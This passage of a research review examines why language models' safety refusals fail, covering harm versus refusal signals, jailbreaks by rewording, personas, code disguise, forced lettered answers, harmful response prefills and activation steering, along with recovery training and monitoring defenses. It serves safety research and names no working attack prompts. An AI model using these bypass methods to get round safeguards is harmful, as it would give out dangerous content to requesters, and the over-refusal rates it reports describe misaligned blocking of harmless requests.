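Suppose every request has a sharp boundary somewhere along the five levels, below which the model always refuses and above which it always complies. In the Qwen3 results, 2% of requests would then cross at the original wording, another 2% at the second level, 7% at the third, 45% at the fourth and 21% at the fifth, while 23% would never cross. This assumption fits the figures exactly, with an empty instability band.

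The ASR is still harder to interpret because one unsafe response out of eight counts as a success, and the judge labels even partial or hedged leaks as unsafe. If all heavily reformulated requests had the same compliance probability $p$, an ASR of 56% would require

$$1-(1-p)^8=0.56,\qquad p\approx 9.8\%.$$

Even the final 77% would correspond to only about a 17% chance of compliance on each attempt. The same ASR could therefore come from a model that refuses each request on most attempts or from one that answers most requests on every attempt.

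Results at a lower temperature help separate these cases. If a single choice between refusing and complying decided the response, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 would multiply the log-odds of that choice by four. A compliance probability of 9.8% would then drop to about 0.01%, and the ASR over eight responses would drop from 56% to about 0.1%. In the actual test, the ASR dropped only to 51%. At the final level, it fell from 77% to 74% in Qwen3, from 90% to 89% in Llama 3.2, and from 42% to 33% in Llama 2.

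Most of the successes therefore don't seem to be chance compliance with prompts that the model usually refuses. This is evidence against a band of prompts with rare compliance, but it doesn't establish sharp boundaries, because a prompt with a 70% chance of compliance at the higher temperature would also keep succeeding at the lower one. Llama 2's nine-point drop suggests that chance matters for a minority of requests.

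Wu and colleagues also compare the meanings of the eight responses to each prompt. They expect the responses to differ most inside the band, where refusals and answers mix, and to become similar again beyond it. Qwen3 roughly fits this pattern, with an average distance of 0.094 for the original requests, 0.150 for heavily reformulated ones and 0.114 in the longer context. But in Llama 3.2, the distance for the original requests is 0.359, more than twice the distance at the final level, although their ASR is only 2%. Refusals can evidently differ a lot in meaning, so this measure can't identify the band without the labels.

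The eight labels for each prompt would largely settle the question. If all heavily reformulated requests had a compliance probability of 9.8%, about 44% would get no unsafe responses, 38% one, 14% two and 4% more than two. With sharp boundaries, 44% would get none and 56% would get eight. A mixture of the two would produce peaks at zero and eight, with some requests in between. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no calibrated method for assigning individual prompts to the stable or unstable regions.

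### Separate signals for harm and refusal

We can't tell from a low projection onto the refusal direction whether the model missed the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a separate harm signal by comparing activations at two positions. Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after it. The first position is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second is the last token of the template, just before the model writes its first word.

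They chose these positions because removing the template tokens that follow the request made models refuse harmful requests much less often. So part of the decision to refuse seems to form after the request ends.

To see what each position encodes, the researchers examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to the cluster of harmful requests it refused or the cluster of harmless requests it answered. At the end of the request, the activations tended to cluster by harmfulness, while at the end of the template they clustered by whether the model refused.

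The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harm direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests makes the model refuse, so the refusal rate alone can't distinguish their effects.

Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

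This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No", so the direction may make that word more likely however the model judges the request. In a discussion of their online summary, Zhao and colleagues explain that the direction elicits words that express refusal, and that without the two fixed answers the model may decline to answer. Neutral labels such as "1" and "2" would avoid this ambiguity.

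### Does the harm signal follow the meaning?

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. They used the harm signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Latent Guard detected 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, detected 17.8%. If this result held for rewording in general, models would usually still represent a reworded harmful request as harmful but fail to refuse it.

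Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) reported less encouraging results from a larger test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models, using prompts with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak templates. They first checked whether each reading followed the harmfulness of the request or the model's own decision.

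Their main test uses prompts on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that model A's score is higher for a random prompt that A refused than for one that it answered, and define $\pi_{BA}$ in the same way for model B. Then

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

$\Pi_{AB}$ is exactly 0 if A and B give identical scores to each prompt, because each prompt that A refused is one that B answered, so any advantage for A is an equal disadvantage for B. $\Pi_{AB}$ is positive when each model's score follows its own refusals. For comparison, using the probability that the model's first word is a refusal as the score gives 0.45 to 0.49.

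The results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. The signal at the end of the template follows each model's decision, while the signal at the end of the request is largely independent of it. But the request signal became much less reliable when the wording changed. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs ranked prompts by harm better than the original Latent Guard. More flexible classifiers trained on the same activations only matched classifiers that used ordinary text embeddings.

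The harm signal also failed on persuasive prompts, where Latent Guard had seemed strongest. The signal at the end of the request caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. One difference from the earlier test is that Mishra and colleagues let each monitor flag only as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The earlier 75% counts only harmful prompts, and a monitor can catch more of those by flagging more prompts overall.

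The signal at the end of the template caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the phrase search for refusals caught 32%. Part of this gain comes from refusals that the search missed, and the signal follows the model's decision, so the gain doesn't show hidden recognition of harm.

A harm direction can also reflect the word or punctuation at the end of a request. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the projections onto the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A careful test should therefore compare harmful and harmless requests that end in the same token.

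### Different rewordings, different signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak prompt. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal, and prompts that rewrote the request in other terms suppressed the harm signal. In both cases, the other signal stayed high. Prompts that presented the request as code suppressed both signals. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

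An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found a much weaker harm signal at the end of many jailbreak prompts. Models can therefore fail in either way, depending on the rewording.

However, the model complied with the rewritten requests even though its refusal signal was high, which shouldn't happen if that signal controls refusal. The signal was measured at a late layer, where the harm and refusal directions are far apart. This makes the two signals easy to distinguish, but the refusal direction at that layer may not be the one that most affects the response. Removing that direction from the model's activations on plain requests and checking whether it stops refusing would test this.

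### What refusal reads

A clear harm signal is useful only if the computation behind refusal uses it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cleanly separates harmful from harmless requests, with the two groups' averages about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction. But the cosine between this direction and the later refusal direction is only 0.16.

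That cosine doesn't measure how much of the harm signal refusal uses, because a later layer could read the entire signal and write its result in a completely different direction. Measuring this requires an intervention, and Reblitz-Richardson performed one on the model OLMo 3 7B.

The experiment used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. It copied the part of the activation that lies along directions representing moral content from one request to the other, starting with one direction and increasing to 16. It measured how far this moved the refusal signal, as a share of the effect of copying the whole activation, and did the same for a signal that distinguishes moral approval from disapproval.

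| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more directions continued to affect judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying only the harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content involved in judgement.

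The evidence for this contrast is limited. It comes from 42 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for a summary measure of the gap between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so it is an unusual model for studying refusal.

Results differed in other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral content had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement, while the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.59 on refusal, so refusal in that model seems to use much broader moral information. In Qwen 2.5 7B, moral content had an effect of 0.54 on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgement does.

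The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. During the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with other moral content. The reasoning can change the outcome, so recognising harm in the prompt doesn't settle the decision in a model like this. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. The opposite argument made it answer six of ten harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

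### Changing the persona or the answer format

A model can also stop refusing when the topic stays the same. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) calculated a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations when a model was told to be compliant and when it was told the opposite. Adding this direction to Llama 3.1 8B as it responded to 313 harmful prompts reduced its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

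About 56% of Llama's responses were degenerate, for example incoherent, and 42% bypassed the refusal, so most of the lost refusals didn't become useful answers. Zhong and Li didn't test the effect of adding a random vector of the same size, so general damage to the model may account for some of the lost refusals.

They argue that the persona acts late, after the model has already computed its refusal signal. Their evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so this mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 predictably had no effect, because they hadn't added it yet. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because removing the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The persona direction therefore continues to affect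 refusal for at least two layers after it is added, but the experiment doesn't show where a persona written into a prompt would act. The persona prompts that Chua and colleagues studied are better evidence on that point, since those prompts left the harm signal high.

The answer format can matter as much as the persona. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model often refused them as open questions but almost never when it had to choose a lettered answer. Its lettered answers were about as accurate on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused. The model therefore used relevant knowledge in its lettered answers that it withheld when the questions were open.

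For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.035 with lettered answers, close to the value of about 0.03 for ordinary harmless questions. The instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause of the drop. In Qwen3 8B, the same differences were much weaker and noisier.

One explanation for the missing refusals is that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When the researchers disabled ten of the model's attention heads that promote these letters, the probability of a typical first word of a refusal rose from about 0.8% to 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the explanation, but 5% is still low, so the ten heads account for only a small part of the missing refusals.

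A single-letter answer reveals less than a written explanation, so refusing less often in this format may be partly reasonable. The experiment measured the refusal signal but not a separate harm signal, so it doesn't show whether the model still represented the questions as hazardous.

### Two failures and their repairs

Semantic depth can therefore fail in two ways. In failed recognition, the new wording removes the harm signal, so nothing triggers a refusal. In failed use, the signal remains but doesn't trigger a refusal.

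Both failures can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose models C and D each answer 40 of 100 reworded harmful requests. Model C recognises only 60 of the 100 as harmful and refuses those 60. Model D recognises all 100 but still refuses only 60. A perfect monitor of the harm signal would catch all 40 of model D's failures and none of model C's.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give a clear example of models that recognize harm but often fail to use that recognition to refuse. They trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations of each original model, then applied it unchanged to 138 versions further trained on harmless data. At the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of the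 harmful ones. At the end of the template, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusals had weakened. The requests were plainly worded, so the result doesn't show that recognition would survive rewording.

If a model fails to recognize reworded requests as harmful, it needs training to recognize the same harmful meaning in different wordings. The training data would need harmful requests in many styles and languages, along with similarly worded harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal wouldn't help, because the harm signal is missing.

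Failed use requires that stronger link instead. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions on harmful prompts. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines of the activations with the two directions, and $m$ is a target value, the training minimises

$$\max(0,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,m-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. On harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages both signals. The method applies the same idea to activations during the response, in case the model detects the harm only after it has started to answer. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

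This training raises both the harm signal and the refusal signal, so it addresses both failures, and it also includes ordinary examples of refusals. The lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show which failure the training repaired.

Before choosing a fix, researchers could test why the model answers a reworded harmful request by raising the request's harm signal to the level of the plainly worded version. If the model then refuses, the signal can still trigger refusal, and the rewording probably kept the model from recognizing the harm. If the signal was already high, or if raising it has no effect, the problem lies in how the model uses the signal. Researchers should also apply the same increase to harmless requests worded in the same style, because a large enough increase can make a model refuse almost anything.

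## How far into a response safety training reaches

A model that fails to detect the harm in a request could still detect it later, while writing the answer. Whether it can then change its response depends on how far into the response its safety training reaches. In 2024, Qi and colleagues called current safety training shallow because it did little more than make models open with a basic refusal.

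### Comparing two models token by token

To find where training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues gave the base model and its safety-trained version the same harmful request $x$ and the same harmful answer $y$. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ:

$$D_k=\sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

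The sum runs over all possible tokens $v$, and $D_k$ is 0 if the models' predictions are identical. Both models receive the harmful answer up to position $k$ as input, whether or not they would have generated it.

In a made-up example, each position allows only two tokens, one that continues the harmful answer and one that begins a refusal.

| Position | Base model continues | Safety-trained model continues | $D_k$ |
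|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 2.22 |
| 2 | 95% | 80% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 97% | 96% | 0.002 |

The safety-trained model has a 0.8% chance ($0.01\times0.80\times0.96$) of writing all three harmful tokens, compared with 83% for the base model. But if the first harmful token is already in place, the safety-trained model writes the other two 77% of the time, not far below the base model's 92%.

Qi and colleagues found that, for harmful answers to 330 requests, the divergence in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

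A large divergence deep in a response doesn't prove that the model is safe there, because any difference between the models can raise it. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that divergence stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts but low on general ones. A model that had only learned a new style of reasoning for sensitive topics could produce the same result. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines depth by behaviour, as a set position in the output at which the model refuses.

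### What the opening words decide

Qi and colleagues also made the base models begin their responses with a typical refusal phrase. The share of harmful responses, normally more than two thirds, fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma. In ordinary text, help rarely follows an apology and a refusal, so a base model has already learned to keep refusing after such an opening. Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words. The divergence curves suggest that real training does this, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

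The opposite test gives a safety-trained model the first few tokens of a harmful answer and lets it continue. Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase comes within the first five tokens, and the rate then levels off. Even after 40 tokens, 43% of the responses weren't harmful, so some effect of the training seems to persist.

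A harmful start can also arise by chance. When Qi and colleagues sampled responses from the same model under many settings, they obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. If a model can't recover from such a start, any sample that opens without a refusal is likely to become a full answer, so shallow training can widen the instability band.

These results come from models with very rigid refusals, and newer models are less predictable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for typical refusal openings with a judge's reading of the whole response. The search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses as refusals, while the judge counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search counted fewer refusals than the judge, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because it words its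 refusals more conversationally. The first few tokens are a poorer guide to the outcome in these models, although that doesn't show how well they recover from a harmful start.

### Why training stops at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to the training data. People who write example responses don't start by giving harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, those responses almost never show it recovering from a harmful opening.

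*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the size of the training updates. If a model gives the target token probability $p$, supervised tuning raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, so the increase is proportional to 0.95. After "I cannot fulfil your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.99, so the increase is proportional to only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves the model's predictions for later tokens almost unchanged if those tokens are nearly certain.

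Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, where the training updates are still substantial. A refusal can also be hundreds of tokens long, so the later updates could add up. But in supervised tuning, those updates teach the model how to continue a refusal, not how to abandon a harmful answer, because the examples contain no harmful answers. The lack of such examples may therefore matter more than the small size of the later updates.

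### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues filled this gap with 256 recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the cases $k$ was 0, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training raised the probability of the refusal $r$ after the harmful start $h_{\le k}$ by minimising

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

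The training data also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful content before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised strings, 330 requests used above | 36.5% | 18.4% |
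| Optimised strings, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Training seemed to make Llama only slightly worse at answering ordinary requests. Its answers beat a fixed reference model's 49.5% of the time after training, down from 51.8%. *Saffron-1* (2025), which proposes a rival method, shows several responses in which the recovery-trained model repeats the same phrases, but these are too few to show how common the problem is.

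The improvement is also weaker at positions the training didn't cover. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of further training the same Llama model. They then placed a harmful passage of 25 to 100 tokens either at the start of the response or at a random point in a refusal. The ranges show the share of harmful continuations across passage lengths.

| Further training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage later |
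|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harm at varied positions | 7–21% | 3–6% |

A harmful passage usually turned the ordinary model back towards a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusal. Each kind of recovery training worked best where the model had been trained to recover, so no single number of tokens describes how far into a response a model's safety training reaches.

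Longer harmful starts give a similar result: recovery training helps but falls far short of full protection. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B with harmful starts of 500 tokens. This version refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful start of only 100 tokens.

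### Does a model lose track of the harm?

A model may continue a harmful answer because it no longer represents the request as harmful. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the end of the request, where it was more than 98% accurate. When they forced the response to open with a compliant phrase and applied the same classifier to the later tokens, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the style of the opening overwrites the model's representation of the user's intent.

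However, the model can still read the request. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't change the harm signal at the end of the request. The classifier can no longer find that signal at the new tokens, but those tokens might represent harm along a different direction.

Zhang and colleagues found that the signal remains easy to read at the template tokens just before the reply. Safety training repeatedly pairs these tokens with the decision to refuse. When they inserted the tokens again in the middle of a harmful response, models often stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after a harmful start of 500 tokens.

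They also trained classifiers on activations from many depths. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy at the inserted tokens, but did clearly worse at the last token the model had written. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues about the written tokens but shows that the model can still recover whether a conversation is harmful. A system that used the inserted-token classifier to stop responses blocked nearly 100% of harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped answers to ordinary questions.

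After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the harm is visible in the answer itself, so high accuracy at that point doesn't necessarily mean that the model has kept track of the user's intent. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, flagged 91% to 95% of the same responses. A better test of whether the model keeps track of intent would use a response whose first part is harmless on its own, so that only the request reveals the harm.

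### Suppressing harmful tokens or guarding the decision

Some newer methods try to make harmful text less likely throughout the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied direct preference optimisation to three models with their refusals removed, presenting the training examples in order from easy to hard. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer was already closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They measured suppression at position $t$ of an unsafe response as

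$$\delta(t)=\ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less likely with standard training ($e^{3.3}$) and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum ($e^{9.0}$). Standard training is not strictly shallow, because it also changes later tokens.

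The models with standard training still gave harmful answers after 34% to 60% of harmful starts, and those trained with the curriculum did so after 15% to 29%. A model can avoid the exact words of one harmful answer and write a different one, so measuring how much it suppresses particular tokens overstates how well it recovers.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest. Their models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. One version of the training uses a simple rule to reward the model if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation, while another uses a judge model to rate the reply.

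The training mostly changed the assessment and the decision. Divergence from an untrained model using the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. In five tests with harmful requests spread over several messages, the average share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the rule and 92.9% with the judge. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 46.1% to 93.4% with the rule and 87.6% with the judge. So a model can become much safer even if its behaviour after the decision changes little.

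The decision controls the reply. When Ma and colleagues replaced the model's decision with "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training. Leaving out the decision but keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change they tried. On conversations written by human testers, that version did worse than the original model with no defence.

The main drawback was over-refusal. With the rule-based reward, Llama refused 20.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 10.0%, and Qwen3 refused 26.4%, up from 7.2%. The method also leaves a weak point, because changing the decision can make the reply less safe as well as safer. How much this matters depends on whether a user can write part of the response. A reliable early decision may be enough if the developer prevents that, but if users can edit the response or run the model themselves, the model also needs to recover later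 in the response.

### Safety checks from pretraining onwards

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, began safety training during pretraining. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict from a small safety classifier after each one. After an unsafe segment, the verdict named the type of harm and the text ended. The model therefore learned to check its own writing after each segment and stop if it judged that segment unsafe.

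Their main models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared this method with adding verdicts only during later supervised tuning. The model with verdicts from the start recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other, though slightly fewer of its unsafe verdicts were correct (94.9%, compared with 97.8%). It was also more likely to keep writing verdicts after a harmful start. Because the checks recur, its protection depends on the model continuing to check rather than on the first few tokens.

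Li and colleagues also tested whether removing harmful text from pretraining would be enough. They invented a world of drugs and their effects in which the only harmful information was how to cause a given injury. Models with 135 million weights could work this out from harmless statements about side effects, and they gave harmful answers in 30.6% of tests that supplied the start of the response. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought this rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% with all the data to 53.9%. With verdicts in the text, the harmful rate was 7.6% and accuracy was 75.0%.

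Li and colleagues found lower failure rates at every size they tried, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights, so it is unclear how well this would work in a leading commercial model. The benefit also largely disappears if someone fine-tunes the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Refusal in models that reason first

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse can come at any point before the reply. To find where it happens, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five reasoning texts per prompt and five replies per reasoning text, then scored compliance from 0 to 1.

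Replies to the same prompt varied much less when the reasoning was held fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation was only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether this model refused. For some prompts in the instability band, the instability may therefore come entirely from the reasoning, which sometimes leads to refusal and sometimes to compliance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 such prompts for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and sampled ten new completions each time. In a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

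Small differences in the first sentence of the response could reverse the outcome. For one request, the average compliance score was 0.98 when that sentence presented the question as something the model itself was trying to work out, and 0.00 when an otherwise very similar sentence said that someone else was asking. Each result came from 15 samples. A Qwen model trained on outputs from the same source scored 1.00 and 0.13. These prompts were chosen because their outcomes varied, so the results don't show that most refusals are this fragile. But they indicate that the boundary between refusal and compliance can be thin within a response as well as between prompts.

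Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, locate the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to each token. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped at the last few tokens before the reply. Better-trained models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues trace the drop to a small share of attention heads, which fits earlier evidence, reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), that a few components account for most of a model's refusal. Further training on the 1.7% of safety examples with the largest drops improved safety about as much as training on all of them.

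The two studies appear to disagree about the same model, the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The choice of prompts may explain this, because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests with mixed outcomes. Another possible explanation is that the classifier detects discussion of harm in the reasoning rather than an intention to refuse. Comparing its scores on reasoning that leads to refusal and to compliance would help explain the disagreement. If the first sentence determines whether the model refuses, the two sets of scores should separate long before the final drop.

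### Response depth and semantic depth on the same models

A request can get a harmful answer only if the model fails to refuse at the start and then fails to stop. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the response to prompt $x$ opens without a refusal, and $s(x)$ the chance that the model then stops before giving harmful content. Ignoring responses that open with a refusal and comply anyway, the compliance probability is

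$$\pi(x)=q(x)\,\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr).$$

In a made-up example, model E opens without a refusal 1% of the time for a plain request and 90% of the time for a reworded one, but it recovers from 95% of those openings. Model F opens without a refusal 1% of the time for either wording and never recovers.

| | Plain request | Reworded request | Harmful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E complies | 0.05% | 4.5% | 5% |
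| Model F complies | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Model F has good semantic depth and no response depth. Model E usually starts to comply with reworded requests, but its response depth means that it recovers and refuses in most cases. This holds only if recovery is as reliable for reworded requests as for plainly worded ones. If the rewording also makes the harm harder to detect partway through the response, and the recovery rate drops to 50%, Model E complies 45% of the time.

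Several studies test both kinds of depth. Zhou and colleagues trained four models to stop after harmful starts and optimised strings, using a penalty that grew with every token whose activations still matched the harmful intent. They didn't train on requests reworded by another language model or disguised as code. The table shows attack success rates after the models' standard safety training and after the new training.

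| Model | Harmful start | Reworded by another model | Disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% → 0% | 24.2% → 12.5% | 80.2% → 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% → 0% | 28.6% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.6% → 0% | 36.7% → 16.5% | 93.3% → 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.4% → 0% | 29.3% → 14.5% | 74.6% → 25.4% |

Training models to stop even after a compliant opening partly carried over to new wordings of requests. All four models stopped after every compliant opening in the test, but they still answered between an eighth and a quarter of the disguised requests. Some of the figures for disguised requests before this training come from other papers, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the remaining failure rate.

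The original Llama 2 7B Chat shows the reverse pattern. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, automatic rewording got past it for only 5.5% to 7.5% of requests, while in tests by Qi and colleagues, a harmful five-token start to its response got past it 42.1% of the time. The request sets differed, and Zhou and colleagues list a higher rewording rate of 24.2% for this model, but that is still well below 42.1%.

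The curriculum experiments suggest that the two quantities often improve together. Kumar and colleagues trained each of their three models in five ways and tested each version with harmful starts and optimised strings. Across the five versions, the correlation between the two success rates is 0.96 for Llama 3, 0.94 for Yi and 0.77 for Qwen3. However, one method reduced the success of harmful starts on Qwen3 from 60.0% to 43.0% without clearly changing the success of optimised strings (31.6% before, 34.3% after). The correlations are based on only five versions per model, and optimised strings are an imperfect test of semantic depth because they usually work by making the model open with agreement.

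*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) also reports that training against harmful response openings improved resistance to optimised adversarial strings and multi-turn attacks. Lyu and colleagues found that training on responses with harmful content at varied positions reduced the success rate of reworded harmful requests from 5.5–7.5% to 1.0%. They compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on the same number of ordinary refusal examples, so part of the gain may come from more safety training.

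The overlap may be partly because an answer often reveals harmful intent that the prompt disguises. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the prompt but easier as the response grew. Their mid-response checks cut the average success rate of several prompt-based attacks from over 50% to below 3%. Checks during the response can therefore compensate for poor semantic depth without improving the model's understanding of the prompt.

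A single flaw in training could also limit both. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training rewards simple associations between alarming words and standard refusal openings. Once these associations produce the right responses to the training prompts, further training does little to teach the model what makes a request harmful. This could explain why a model would respond only to certain words in the prompt and change only the first words of its response. However, the argument rests on a simplified mathematical model, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that fixing one weakness doesn't remove the other.

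Requiring a lettered answer may connect the two kinds of depth more directly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals begin with "I", which almost never begins its other answers. If the required format blocks that opening, the failure to refuse shows up as a change in prompt space, but its immediate cause is at the first token of the response.

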